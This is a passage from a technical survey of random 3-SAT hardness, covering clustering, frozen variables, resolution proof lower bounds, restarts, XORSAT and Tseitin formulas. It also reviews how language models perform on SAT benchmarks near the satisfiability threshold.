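The backbone is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. In the seven-clause formula it contains only a, which is false in both solutions. Some authors call backbone variables frozen, but from here on a variable is frozen in a cluster if it has the same value in every solution in that cluster. All four variables in the seven-clause formula are frozen in each cluster, because each cluster has only one solution.

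A large satisfiable formula below the threshold cannot have a large backbone. If the backbone contained a fixed fraction of the variables, each new random clause would have a fixed chance of contradicting it, and a handful of clauses would make the formula unsatisfiable, which cannot happen while the density is clearly below the threshold. Monasson and colleagues calculated that in 3-SAT the backbone appears all at once at the threshold, and in their experiments it contained about half of the variables. Above the threshold, they define the backbone as the variables that have the same value in every assignment violating the fewest clauses. Individual clusters can contain frozen variables even when the formula as a whole has almost no backbone.

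| Density | Change in large 3-SAT formulas | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.86 | Solutions separate into clusters | Physicists' calculation |
| about 4.2635 | Most solutions are in clusters with frozen variables | Physicists' calculation |
| between 4.2635 and 4.267 | All solutions are in clusters with frozen variables | Inferred from the rows above and below |
| 4.267 | No solutions remain | Physicists' calculation, with a matching proved upper bound |

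Frozen variables are a plausible cause of difficulty because a search heading for a particular cluster must set all of them correctly. If it sets each one correctly with probability 0.95, it has about a 0.6% chance of setting 100 correctly and about a 5 in 10²³ chance of setting 1,000 correctly. *The Backtracking Survey Propagation Algorithm for Solving Random K-SAT Problems* (Marino, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2015) cites a theorem that a cluster has either no frozen variables or at least a certain fraction of them, about 3% for 3-SAT near the threshold.

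Ardelius and Zdeborová looked for the density at which every solution becomes frozen. They began with formulas that contained every possible clause, removed clauses at random one by one, and noted when the first solution appeared and when the first unfrozen one did. To test a solution, they marked a variable as free if each of its clauses had another true literal or a variable already marked, and repeated this until nothing changed. They counted the solution as unfrozen if every variable ended up marked. With up to 100 variables and 20,000 repetitions, they estimated the density at 4.254 ± 0.009.

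The best algorithm of the time stopped working at about 4.252 clauses per variable, close to Ardelius and Zdeborová's estimate of 4.254 for the freezing threshold. They took this agreement as strong support for the idea that frozen clusters prevent every known algorithm from finding solutions. Marino and colleagues later solved formulas of a million variables beyond 4.254, and argued that the estimate was too low because it came from small formulas. But every solution they found was unfrozen, which is consistent with the idea.

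### Why local moves get stuck

Local search works by reducing the number of violated clauses to zero. Once the solutions have separated into clusters, there are also exponentially many local minima, which are assignments that violate a few clauses and that no single variable flip improves. To leave one, the search may have to violate more clauses before it can violate fewer. If each additional violated clause makes a move ten times less likely, escaping a minimum that requires 30 additional violations takes on the order of 10³⁰ attempts. Where the number of additional violations required grows in proportion to n, the search time grows exponentially.

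This account predicts trouble from 3.86 upwards, but simulated annealing works up to 4.11. Angelini and colleagues also tested a greedy version that accepts sideways moves but never a move that increases the number of violated clauses. It still found solutions up to about 4.04, in time that grew only slightly faster than n.

One reason is that clustering describes most solutions, while an algorithm needs to find only one. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) distinguishes weak clustering, which allows a vanishingly small share of solutions to lie outside the clusters and connect them, from strong clustering, which allows no exceptions. Search algorithms do not pick solutions uniformly at random, so they can find one of these exceptions. When clauses are long, weak clustering begins at far lower densities than those at which strong clustering is known to occur.

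Angelini and colleagues conjecture that the main obstacle between densities of 3.86 and 4.11 is that many flips leave the number of violated clauses unchanged, and very few of these flips lead towards a solution. The search would then wander until it found one, taking longer as density rises, which would explain why quadratic time is enough at one density but cubic time is needed at a higher one. The conjecture fits the performance of focused Metropolis search, a local search that flips only variables in violated clauses. It has fewer useless moves to choose from and reaches a density of about 4.2.

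### The overlap gap property

Clustering suggests that algorithms will fail, but it does not prove that any do, as *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) points out. The overlap gap property does prove that some algorithms fail. A formula has this property if each pair of its solutions differs in either a small or a large number of variables, never an intermediate number.

The proof applies to stable algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the input does. It also requires the gap to hold between solutions of related formulas, not just within one formula. Suppose that for formulas of 1,000 variables, no two solutions differ in more than 100 but fewer than 300 variables, and that replacing one clause changes the algorithm's output in at most 50 variables.

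A random formula can be turned into a second, independent one by replacing its clauses one at a time. Solutions of two independent formulas are far apart, so the algorithm's output on the last formula differs from its output on the first in at least 300 variables. The distance from the first output starts at zero and has to reach 300 in steps of at most 50. At some stage it must lie between 100 and 300, where no solution can be, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one of the formulas along the way.

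This rules out whole families of algorithms, including local search with a fixed number of sweeps. Once the number of sweeps grows with n, local search is no longer stable in this sense and the proof does not cover it, which is why Angelini and colleagues consider the theory insufficient for their results.

The proofs for random k-SAT apply when clauses are long. For large k, the satisfiability threshold is close to 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per variable, while the best known efficient algorithms stop near (2ᵏ/k) ln k. With 20 literals per clause, these are about 727,000 and 157,000, so over most of the satisfiable range, solutions exist but no known algorithm finds them efficiently. The gap between pairs of solutions appears only at about half the satisfiability threshold, according to *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021). To explain failures at lower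 densities, researchers have to rule out certain arrangements of many solutions.

### Where algorithms stop on 3-SAT

Formulas with three literals per clause behave quite differently. The table lists the highest density at which each of several algorithms finds solutions to large random 3-SAT formulas.

| Algorithm | Works up to density | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-literal rule | 1.63 | Proved |
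| Generalised unit clause | 3.003 | Proved |
| Hajiaghayi and Sorkin's algorithm | 3.52 | Proved |
| Greedy local search with sideways moves | about 4.04 | Measured, near-linear time |
| Simulated annealing | 4.03 to 4.045 | Measured, quadratic time |
| Simulated annealing | 4.11 | Measured, cubic time |
| Focused Metropolis search | about 4.2 | Measured, linear time |
| Focused Metropolis search | about 4.22 | Measured, quadratic time |
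| Survey-inspired decimation | 4.2525 | Measured, near-linear time |
| Backtracking survey propagation | about 4.267 | Extrapolated from measurements, near-linear time |

The pure-literal rule sets any variable that appears with only one sign. Generalised unit clause repeatedly satisfies a literal from one of the shortest remaining clauses. Mathematicians can prove results about such simple rules because the remaining formula stays random in a way they can track. The gap between 3.52 and 4.2 therefore mostly reflects which algorithms people can analyse.

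Survey-inspired decimation is based on the physicists' description of clusters. It passes numbers back and forth between clauses and variables to estimate how strongly the clusters constrain each variable, sets the most constrained ones, simplifies the formula and repeats. It never revises a choice. Marino and colleagues modified it to unset variables whose values no longer look right, and ran the new version with nine such moves for every ten assignments. Linear extrapolation of their results puts the point of failure at 4.268, very slightly above the satisfiability threshold. They concluded that the new version can probably solve large formulas throughout the satisfiable range.

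If so, large random 3-SAT formulas have almost no region where solutions exist but efficient algorithms cannot find them. The peak in running time near the threshold would then come from the kind of search that DPLL and CDCL solvers do, and from the need to prove that some formulas have no solution. An evaluator who wants satisfiable instances that are hard for a wider range of algorithms would need longer clauses or another problem, perhaps a locked constraint satisfaction problem. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) reports that Zdeborová and Mézard could not find solutions in the clustered region of these problems with any algorithm they tried.

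### Why proofs of unsatisfiability are long

Survey propagation can find solutions but can't prove that there are none. DPLL and CDCL solvers can, by in effect constructing a resolution proof. The resolution rule derives A ∨ B from the clauses x ∨ A and ¬x ∨ B, where x is a variable and A and B are the rest of each clause. A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can make true.

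The nine-clause formula has an eight-step proof. Three of the steps derive ¬a from C1 to C4, as in the example of clause learning. C5 and C9 give a ∨ b. C6 and C7 give a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c, which combines with C8 to give a ∨ ¬b. Combining this with a ∨ b gives a, which combines with ¬a to give the empty clause.

When a DPLL solver exhausts its search tree, the tree yields a resolution proof with no more steps than the tree has nodes. A CDCL solver also derives its learned clauses by resolution. So if a formula's shortest resolution proof is exponentially long, no rule for choosing variables can make either kind of solver fast on it.

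Random formulas have long proofs because they are expanding, meaning that every small set of clauses contains many different variables, most of which also appear in clauses outside the set. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson showed in four steps that this expansion forces proofs to be long.

First, any small set of clauses is satisfiable. It contains so many different variables that each clause can be assigned one of its own and made true by setting that variable correctly. Any contradiction therefore involves many of the original clauses, at least some fixed fraction of n.

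Second, define the score of each clause in the proof as the smallest number of original clauses from which it follows. Original clauses score 1, and the empty clause scores at least that fixed fraction of n. A clause derived by resolution scores at most the sum of the scores of the two clauses it came from. Scores therefore cannot jump from small to large, so some clause in the proof has an intermediate score.

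Third, that clause is long. In the smallest set of original clauses that implies it, many variables appear in exactly one clause because of expansion. The derived clause must contain all of these variables. If it left one out, flipping that variable would satisfy the one clause it appears in without affecting anything else, so the derived clause would follow without that original clause. The derived clause's length is therefore also proportional to n.

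Fourth, Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved that any short resolution proof can be rewritten so that all its clauses are fairly short. Every proof here contains a very long clause, so no short proof exists, and the number of steps must grow exponentially with n.

The contradiction in such a formula is global, so a solver can't find it by examining any small part. But the result applies only to methods that amount to resolution. Coarfa and colleagues note that it does not cover the methods in CPLEX, which reasons with inequalities, or CUDD, which builds diagrams of all the solutions.

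### Early mistakes, heavy tails and restarts

Long proofs also explain why backtracking solvers can struggle with formulas that have many solutions. When a DPLL solver sets variables, some three-literal clauses lose a literal, which leaves the solver with a mixture of two- and three-literal clauses. Achlioptas, Beame and Molloy studied random mixtures with 2.28 three-literal clauses and slightly less than one two-literal clause per variable. Coarfa and colleagues report that these mixtures are almost always unsatisfiable and take a DPLL solver exponential time to refute.

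A solver that reaches such a mixture has already made a mistake, and must complete an exponentially long proof before it can go back and correct that mistake. This is why one DPLL solver takes exponential time at density 3.81. A solver with a better rule for choosing variables avoids these mixtures up to a higher density, so the density at which running time becomes exponential depends on the solver.

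A solver's mistake near the bottom of the search tree wastes a few branches, but one at the top can waste millions. Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran randomised backtracking solvers many times on the same instance and found that running times often had heavy tails. The chance of a run lasting longer than t fell roughly as a power of t, much more slowly than the exponential decline people usually expect. When the tail is heavy enough, a few very long runs determine the average running time.

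For example, suppose a run takes 1 branch with probability 0.4, 2 branches with probability 0.24, 4 with probability 0.144, and so on, with the number of branches doubling and the probability being multiplied by 0.6 at each step. The median run takes 2 branches, but the mean is infinite because each term in its sum is 1.2 times the one before. Even if no run could exceed 2⁵⁰ branches, the mean would be more than 20,000.

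If the solver abandons any run that hasn't finished after 4 branches and starts again with new random choices, each run has a 0.784 probability of finishing within that limit. The solver then needs just under 3 branches on average, including those in abandoned runs. Restarts help this much because most runs are short and a bad start doesn't affect the next one's chances.

Gent and Walsh saw a similar spread with the formula that had taken their simpler solver more than 350 million branches. They gave their full DPLL solver 500 reshuffled versions of the unsatisfiable subproblem behind that long search. The solver took a median of 1,497 branches and a mean of 4,550, but it needed 10 or fewer on a tenth of the versions. They judged that running a hundred versions in parallel would solve any of the hard formulas they had found at that size, but doubted that this would keep working for larger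 ones. For a hard formula with 250 variables, the solver needed fewer than 1,000 branches on only 7% of versions, although the shortest proof had 2 branches.

Restarts are less useful close to the threshold. Gent and Walsh found that reshuffling the worst 50-variable 3-SAT formulas changed the search effort by a factor of about 10,000 at density 2.0, but only about ten near the threshold. If every proof that a formula is unsatisfiable is long, restarting can't produce a short run.

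Coarfa and colleagues measured how much solving time varied between instances rather than between runs. For GRASP, the proportion of instances that took at least ten times the median time rose sharply between densities 3.7 and 4.3, peaking at about 4.2. CUDD had no such outliers. It does not guess values for variables, so it has no early wrong guesses to undo.

### 2-SAT and XORSAT

2-SAT shows how much abrupt failure depends on the algorithm. It has a sharp threshold but is solvable in linear time, because mistakes show up immediately. When a solver sets a variable, every two-literal clause containing it either becomes true or has one literal left, which unit propagation then sets to true. If propagation ends without a conflict, the remaining clauses are all original clauses that the solver has not touched. They have a solution if the whole formula does, so the choice was safe and the solver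 never needs to undo it. In 3-SAT, propagation can end with shortened clauses left over, so a mistake can go undetected.

Monasson and colleagues studied mixtures of 2-SAT and 3-SAT, in which a fraction p of the clauses have three literals and the rest have two. The problem is NP-complete for any fixed p above zero, but NP-completeness describes only the worst case. At the point where half of the random formulas were satisfiable, the median amount of search by a DPLL-type solver grew only linearly with n at p = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, but exponentially at p = 0.6. In theory, the change comes at about p = 0.41, above which the backbone appears all at once at the threshold instead of growing gradually from zero. Below that value, the two-literal clauses alone determine the threshold, which is at density 1/(1 − p).

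Monasson and colleagues suggested that a backbone that appears suddenly makes search slow, since a solver that sets a backbone variable wrongly takes a long time to detect the mistake. *Spines of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* considers this argument problematic but proves a version of it for a different quantity, the spine. The spine contains every variable that some satisfiable part of the formula forces to one value. If the spine grows continuously at the threshold, resolution proofs are shorter than any exponential in n. This supports the link between sudden changes in structure and long searches, but only for solvers based on resolution.

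XORSAT shows how much that restriction matters. Each constraint fixes whether the number of true variables among three is odd or even. Random instances have a sharp threshold at about 0.918 constraints per variable, and their solutions form clusters well below that density. Montanari and colleagues note that the clusters contain frozen variables as soon as they appear, and Angelini and colleagues add that XORSAT has the overlap gap property. Every structural sign in this section suggests that XORSAT should be at least as hard as 3-SAT.

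XORSAT is easy because its constraints are linear equations. With true written as 1 and false as 0, each constraint specifies whether the sum of its variables is odd or even. If a + b + c is odd and a + b + d is even, adding the two equations cancels a and b and shows that c + d is odd. Gaussian elimination repeats this step until it reaches a solution or a contradiction, which takes at most on the order of n³ operations for n variables. It never moves from one assignment to a nearby one, so barriers between clusters do not affect it. The proof based on the overlap gap does not apply either, because it covers only stable algorithms, and changing one equation can change Gaussian elimination's answer in a large fraction of the variables.

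The same problem becomes very hard if each equation is written as four three-literal clauses and given to a plain DPLL solver. These clauses have the same expansion property as those of random 3-SAT, so above the threshold every resolution proof is exponentially long. An instance can therefore be easy for one algorithm and infeasible for another, and the presence of a sharp threshold is not enough to tell which algorithms will solve it easily. An evaluator who calls an XORSAT task hard is right about an agent that tries assignments and backtracks, but wrong about one that recognises the equations and eliminates variables.

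## How language models perform on formulas near the threshold

A language model that receives a formula as text can write out a search, guess an assignment and check it, or judge whether it is satisfiable from how long and crowded it looks. Its success rate therefore doesn't necessarily follow clause density the way a solver's running time does. Researchers have found conflicting results. Accuracy on formulas with up to 10 variables dipped around the satisfiability threshold and recovered beyond it, but on formulas with 75 variables, most models got worse as density rose.

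### Menu puzzles with up to ten variables

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, gave language models about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 3 to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11. They wrote the formulas in two ways. In the menu form, each variable is a dish and each clause is a diner, who is satisfied if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. In the raw form, each clause is a list of numbers, with a minus sign for negation. Clause C3 of the seven-clause formula, ¬a ∨ b ∨ d, is a diner who likes dishes b and d and dislikes dish a in the menu form, and the list [−1, 2, 4] in the raw form.

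The decision version of the task asked only whether a solution exists. The search version also asked for a solution, which the researchers checked with a SAT solver.

Hazra and colleagues compared four ordinary language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3) with DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

On the search version, the ordinary models did well at low density, dropped to about 10% accuracy in the hard region around the threshold, and did better again at high density. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help in the hard region. R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy ones.

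Answering "no solution" every time would have beaten the 10% score wherever more than a tenth of the formulas were unsatisfiable, so the ordinary models must mostly have proposed assignments that did not work. They also often called unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable on the decision version. R1 usually recognised that a solution existed, but often failed to find it.

Among satisfiable formulas, the ordinary models also did better when the satisfiability ratio was higher, both in the hard region and outside it, while R1's accuracy hardly changed. This ratio is the number of solutions divided by the number of possible assignments. The seven-clause formula has 2 solutions among 16 assignments, a ratio of 0.125. Since the ratio is the chance that a random assignment satisfies the formula, one would expect this pattern from models that propose a plausible assignment and rarely repair it. But the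 ratio also depends on the number of variables. A formula with only one solution has a ratio of 0.125 with 3 variables and about 0.001 with 10, so part of the effect may come from longer formulas.

Hazra and colleagues read R1's reasoning and found unit propagation, backtracking and common rules for choosing variables, whereas GPT-4o made greedy choices and did not backtrack. R1's errors were mostly in bookkeeping. It stopped before exploring the whole search tree, considered only 47 of 48 clauses, or treated a variable as still set after undoing that choice. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar failures on larger SAT instances, including incomplete assignments and overlooked clauses.

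### The threshold at ten variables

Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments. R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, or about 31 per assignment, which is almost enough to list them all. A DPLL solver needs only a handful of branches at this size. The low scores in the hard region therefore can't be due to an enormous search.

The 4.267 threshold is also a poor guide here because it describes very large formulas. Extending Kirkpatrick and Selman's fit down to 10 variables gives a 50% point of about 4.8, and extending Crawford and Auton's gives about 5.5. By Kirkpatrick and Selman's fit, the transition at 10 variables is nearly four times as wide as at 75. Hazra and colleagues' data include unsatisfiable formulas at densities as low as 2.6 and satisfiable ones at densities as high as 11.

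At this size, density changes the number of clauses to keep track of, the number of solutions, and the share of formulas with no solution. With 10 variables, a random formula has on average about 270 solutions at density 1 and about 3 at density 4.3. Any of these quantities could affect a model's performance without the model encountering anything like a solver's difficulty peak.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. *BeyondBench* (2025) sets difficulty by distance from the 3-SAT threshold, but uses 4 to 12 variables and densities from 2.5 to 4.5. In both fits, the 50% point is above 4.5 for all of these sizes, so most uniformly random formulas would be satisfiable at every setting.

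### Seventy-five variables

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on formulas with 75 variables, enough to show a clear transition. They generated 320 formulas at each of five densities (3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5).

Most models scored at or near 100% at density 3.5, where every formula in the sample was satisfiable, and close to zero at 5.0 and above, where almost none were. The clearest exceptions were two of OpenAI's reasoning models, GPT-5 and o1. Only GPT-5 gave steadily fewer "satisfiable" answers as density rose, but its share of those answers fell later and much more gradually than the true share of satisfiable formulas.

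The prompt also asked each model how many branches and conflicts it had encountered. A CDCL solver's median number of branches peaked near the threshold, but the models' reported numbers did not. This is weak evidence because the number a model reports need not reflect the work it did, and Zhang and colleagues excluded these reports from their later analysis. The length of a model's reasoning is a better measure of effort. Hazra and colleagues found that R1's reasoning grew longer as density rose and stayed long above the threshold, where a solver's work falls, because R1 kept trying other strategies before concluding that a formula had no solution.

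### How one fixed answer earns high accuracy

Suppose a model answers "satisfiable" every time, and a tester gives it 1,000 formulas at each of four densities. The numbers below are invented.

| Density | Satisfiable, model right | Satisfiable, model wrong | Unsatisfiable, model right | Unsatisfiable, model wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 4.0 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
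| 4.3 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| 5.0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 980 | 2% |

Accuracy drops sharply as density crosses the threshold, even though the model does the same thing at every density. An evaluator who saw only the last column might conclude that the model reasons well on easy formulas and fails abruptly on hard ones.

To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues tested the models only on unsatisfiable formulas, with densities from 3.5 to 4.0. They generated 70 formulas at each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables, but did not run every model at every size. Accuracy fell as formulas grew, dropping sharply from 25 variables upwards. It fell less for reasoning models, while several others almost never recognised a large unsatisfiable formula. Large unsatisfiable formulas are very rare at these densities, so they may not be typical of unsatisfiable formulas in general.

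### Paired formulas

Zhang and colleagues then gave each unsatisfiable formula a satisfiable partner. They edited the formula by flipping the sign of a literal, replacing a literal with a different variable or deleting a clause, until a solver found a solution. In the nine-clause formula from the first section, for example, changing ¬b to b in C8 is enough. The edited formula has one solution, in which only b and d are true.

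The two formulas in each pair have almost the same length and density, so a model can't use either property to tell which one is satisfiable. The accurate differentiation rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets 50% accuracy on such pairs but an ADR of 0, and a model that guesses at random on each formula gets an ADR of 0.25.

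ADR was close to 1 for the smallest formulas. The table gives results for larger formulas and for related problems that the researchers tested in the same way.

| Problem | Model | Size | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | GPT-5 | 25 | 0.79 |
| 3-SAT | GPT-5 | 50 | 0.35, with about 20% of runs completed |
| 3-SAT | o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model | up to 75 | falls with size, but stays above the non-reasoning models |
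| 3-SAT | Non-reasoning models | 25 and above | typically below 0.2 |
| 3-SAT rewritten as vertex cover | GPT-5 | 25 | about 0.27 |
| Graph colouring | GPT-5 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 2-SAT | GPT-5 | 10 to 50 | high throughout |
| 2-SAT | Claude Opus 4 | above 10 | almost complete failure |

The non-reasoning models did worse than a coin toss because they gave the same answer to both members of most pairs. Much of GPT-5's drop from 0.79 to 0.35 at 50 variables could instead come from the time limit, since only a fifth of its runs finished. The 0.35 must leave out the unfinished runs, because an ADR above 0.2 would otherwise be impossible. Counting them as failures would lower it to about 0.07. Tests with a longer limit would be needed to tell how much of the drop comes from timeouts.

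In the vertex cover problem, the model must decide whether a limited number of nodes can touch every edge of a graph. Translating a formula into this problem preserves the answer, but GPT-5's ADR fell from 0.79 to about 0.27. The rewritten problem may also be longer, so the drop may not be due to the new wording alone.

Zhang and colleagues treat ADR as a direct measure of reasoning, which goes further than their results support. On graph colouring, GPT-5's accuracy was 0.77 and its ADR was 0.60. ADR counts a pair only if the model answers both members correctly, so if errors on the two were independent, the expected ADR would be 0.77 × 0.77, or 0.59. This stricter requirement explains why ADR is lower than accuracy, and the gap is not in itself a sign that the model relied on superficial cues.

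The satisfiable partners also tend to have fewer solutions than typical satisfiable formulas. When a single edit to one clause makes a formula satisfiable, every solution must violate the original clause, which fixes the values of three variables. ADR is most useful for detecting a model that gives the same answer regardless of the formula, and an evaluator should report it alongside accuracy on each kind of formula.

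### Why the two studies disagree

| | Hazra and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 3 to 10 | 75 in the density test |
| Clauses near the threshold | about 43 for 10 variables | about 320 |
| Densities | 1 to 11 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Main score | A valid assignment, or a correct "no solution" | A correct "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" |
| Instruction on working | Show all steps | Work step by step, but output only the results |
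| Most models at high density | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy near zero |

The disagreement is mainly about high densities, where almost no formula has a solution and a model can score well only by answering "unsatisfiable". The ordinary models in the smaller test gave this answer more often as formulas got longer. Hazra and colleagues suggest that these models may have associated long inputs with unsatisfiability, and describe models that declared a formula unsatisfiable because it looked too complex. At 75 variables, most models kept answering "satisfiable", so their accuracy never recovered.

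An earlier version of the smaller study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It used the same range of sizes and the same menu puzzles. Accuracy recovered at high density only for GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the best at recognising unsatisfiable formulas. Accuracy stayed low for the older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2.

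A model can produce the easy-hard-easy pattern without searching, by guessing from density. On the invented formulas above, a model that answers "satisfiable" below density 4.3 and "unsatisfiable" at or above it would score 100%, 90%, 50% and 98%. The ordinary models' accuracy also dipped near density 1 in 2-SAT, where the share of satisfiable formulas changes but a solver has no difficulty. Guessing from density would explain that dip, although solutions also become scarce there. A dip in accuracy near the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model searches the way a solver does.

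The prompts may have widened the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked for the results "with no extra explanation", which leaves a model without separate reasoning tokens little room to write out a search. Density and solver cost change together in random formulas, so neither study can separate their effects. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) uses formulas that separate the two.

### Backtracking in written reasoning

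The transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can in principle search properly. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved that for any chosen maximum number of variables and clauses, some transformer can decide every 3-SAT formula up to that size by writing out a backtracking search.

The network has seven layers. At each step it compares the current partial assignment with all the clauses at once and counts how many literals in each clause are not false. It uses these counts to perform unit propagation and detect conflicts. When it detects a conflict, it writes a token that means "backtrack".

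The proof guarantees an answer within p × 2^(p+1) tokens for p variables, which is 20,480 for 10 variables and about 42 million for 20. Pan and colleagues turned the proof into a working network for up to 20 variables and ran it on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas, with 4.1 to 4.4 clauses per variable. It answered every formula correctly and used far fewer tokens than the guarantee allows, never more than 8p × 2^(0.08p), which is about 140 for 10 variables and 485 for 20. If that limit still held at 75 variables, it would be about 38,000 tokens.

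The ordinary models tested on 10-variable formulas could write at least 8,000 tokens. They might need more tokens than this network, because they may have to write out checks that it performs internally, but the comparison suggests that the token limit was not their main obstacle.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a transformer can learn the procedure from examples. They trained small transformers on 500,000 worked searches for formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. The trained models correctly classified more than 99% of new formulas of the same sizes, even when the formulas came in pairs, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, that differed by one literal. Their accuracy fell drastically on formulas with more variables than those in training.

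The researchers kept density near the threshold throughout, so this failure came from size alone. An evaluator who varied density at a fixed size within the training range would have missed it. The proof partly explains the failure. It builds a different network for each maximum size, and small errors in how a network with fixed weights combines information prevent it from handling larger formulas.

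### Recent tests and the use of solvers

The bias towards "satisfiable" also appears in tests of other models. *SATBench* (2025) turns SAT formulas into puzzles written in ordinary language. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 89.4% overall. Among the hardest puzzles, it correctly classified 91.1% of the satisfiable ones but only 65.0% of the unsatisfiable ones. The average score of all the models on the hardest puzzles was 53.3%, barely better than guessing.

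*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven public reasoning models and found that they could get high accuracy by answering "satisfiable" too often, so it required a valid assignment with each such answer. It also counted truncated answers as wrong, which affected one model, Phi4-reasoning-plus, even on moderately large formulas. Some apparent failures of logic therefore came from running out of budget, as with GPT-5's timeouts.

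Accuracy can drop abruptly even without a satisfiability threshold. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on first-order logic, which includes statements about "all" and "some" objects. They scored each problem by its logical operators, nesting and number of reasoning steps, and found that accuracy stayed fairly stable over some ranges of this score and fell sharply over others.

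GPT-5, o1, R1 and the other models named here were released in 2025 or earlier. The sizes at which they failed apply only to those models, so an evaluator testing a late-2026 model would have to measure its limits again. The evaluator would still have to balance the answers and check assignments, as with a model of any age.

When Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate menu puzzles into formulas and passed these to a solver, accuracy rose to about 100% at every density. The training prompt in *SAT-RL* (2026) requires the model to call a named solver, but the evaluation prompt does not mention any solver. For an agent that can run code, clause density may have little effect on success until the formulas are too large for the solver, and the agent is more likely to fail in translating the problem.

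## Whether what is hard for a solver is hard for a model

A benchmark that sets difficulty by distance from the satisfiability threshold, as *BeyondBench* does, relies on the assumption that language models fail more often on formulas that take a solver more work. *SATURN* (2025) questions this assumption and instead grades formulas by the expected size of their solution space. It argues that a model works by trial, checking and reasoning, where a solver's transition would hardly show. This argument is based on how models seem to work, and testing it requires an experiment.

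Random formulas can't test whether what is hard for a solver is hard for a model, because below the threshold, adding clauses both lengthens a formula and makes a solver work harder. A model's accuracy would fall in the same way whether it searches like a solver or just gets less reliable on longer inputs. A proper test needs two kinds of formula that look alike but take a solver very different amounts of work. Lucky Verma (2026) built such a test from Tseitin formulas in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*.

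### Tseitin formulas

A Tseitin formula is built from a graph. Each edge is a variable, and each node has a charge of 0 or 1 that determines whether the number of true edges at that node must be even or odd. The smallest graph in which every node has three edges has four nodes, all joined to one another, and six edges.

| Node | Its edges | Number of true edges must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u, v, w | odd |
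| 2 | u, x, y | even |
| 3 | v, x, z | even |
| 4 | w, y, z | even |

Adding up the number of true edges at each of the four nodes counts every true edge twice, once at each end, so the total is even. But one odd count and three even ones would make the total odd, so no assignment can meet all four requirements. Any three of them can be met together, so the contradiction appears only when all four are combined.

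A Tseitin formula on a connected graph is satisfiable exactly when its charges sum to an even number. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) also uses this rule. If node 4 required an odd number of true variables instead, setting only w to true would satisfy the formula.

Each requirement on three edges takes four clauses in 3-SAT. For node 1 they are u ∨ v ∨ w, u ∨ ¬v ∨ ¬w, ¬u ∨ v ∨ ¬w and ¬u ∨ ¬v ∨ w. The whole example has 16 clauses and six variables, a density of 2.67 clauses per variable. Every graph with three edges at each node gives this density.

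Tseitin formulas are XORSAT instances in which each variable appears in exactly two equations, so the equations can be drawn as the nodes of a graph and the variables as its edges. Anyone who recognises the equations can decide such a formula by counting the odd nodes. A solver based on resolution has no step for adding equations, so its work depends on the shape of the graph.

### Ladders and expanders

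In a ladder graph, rungs join two parallel rows of nodes. A cut between two neighbouring rungs crosses only two edges. A resolution proof can therefore proceed along the ladder from one end, and each stage needs to record only whether those two edges have the same value, which takes two clauses.

Any division of an expander into two large groups of nodes cuts many edges, and stating whether the number of true edges among k is odd or even takes 2^(k−1) clauses, or 524,288 for 20 edges. Every resolution proof for an expander is exponentially long, for the reasons Ben-Sasson and Wigderson gave. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) relates proof length to treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. A ladder of any length has treewidth 2, which guarantees short proofs, but an expander's treewidth grows in proportion to its number of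 nodes.

Verma used random graphs with three edges per node, which are very likely to be expanders, and chose charges with an odd sum so that every formula was unsatisfiable. The ladder formulas had almost the same density as the expander formulas, between 2.4 and 2.62 depending on size. The densities differed slightly because the four corner nodes of a ladder have only two edges each. A ladder formula therefore has eight fewer clauses than an expander formula with the same number of nodes, and eight of its clauses have two literals instead of three.

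The solver was Glucose, which uses CDCL, and its work was measured by the number of conflicts. Each figure below comes from ten formulas.

| Variables (approximate) | Median conflicts, expander | Median conflicts, ladder | Ratio of mean conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 10.2 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 28.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 51.4 |

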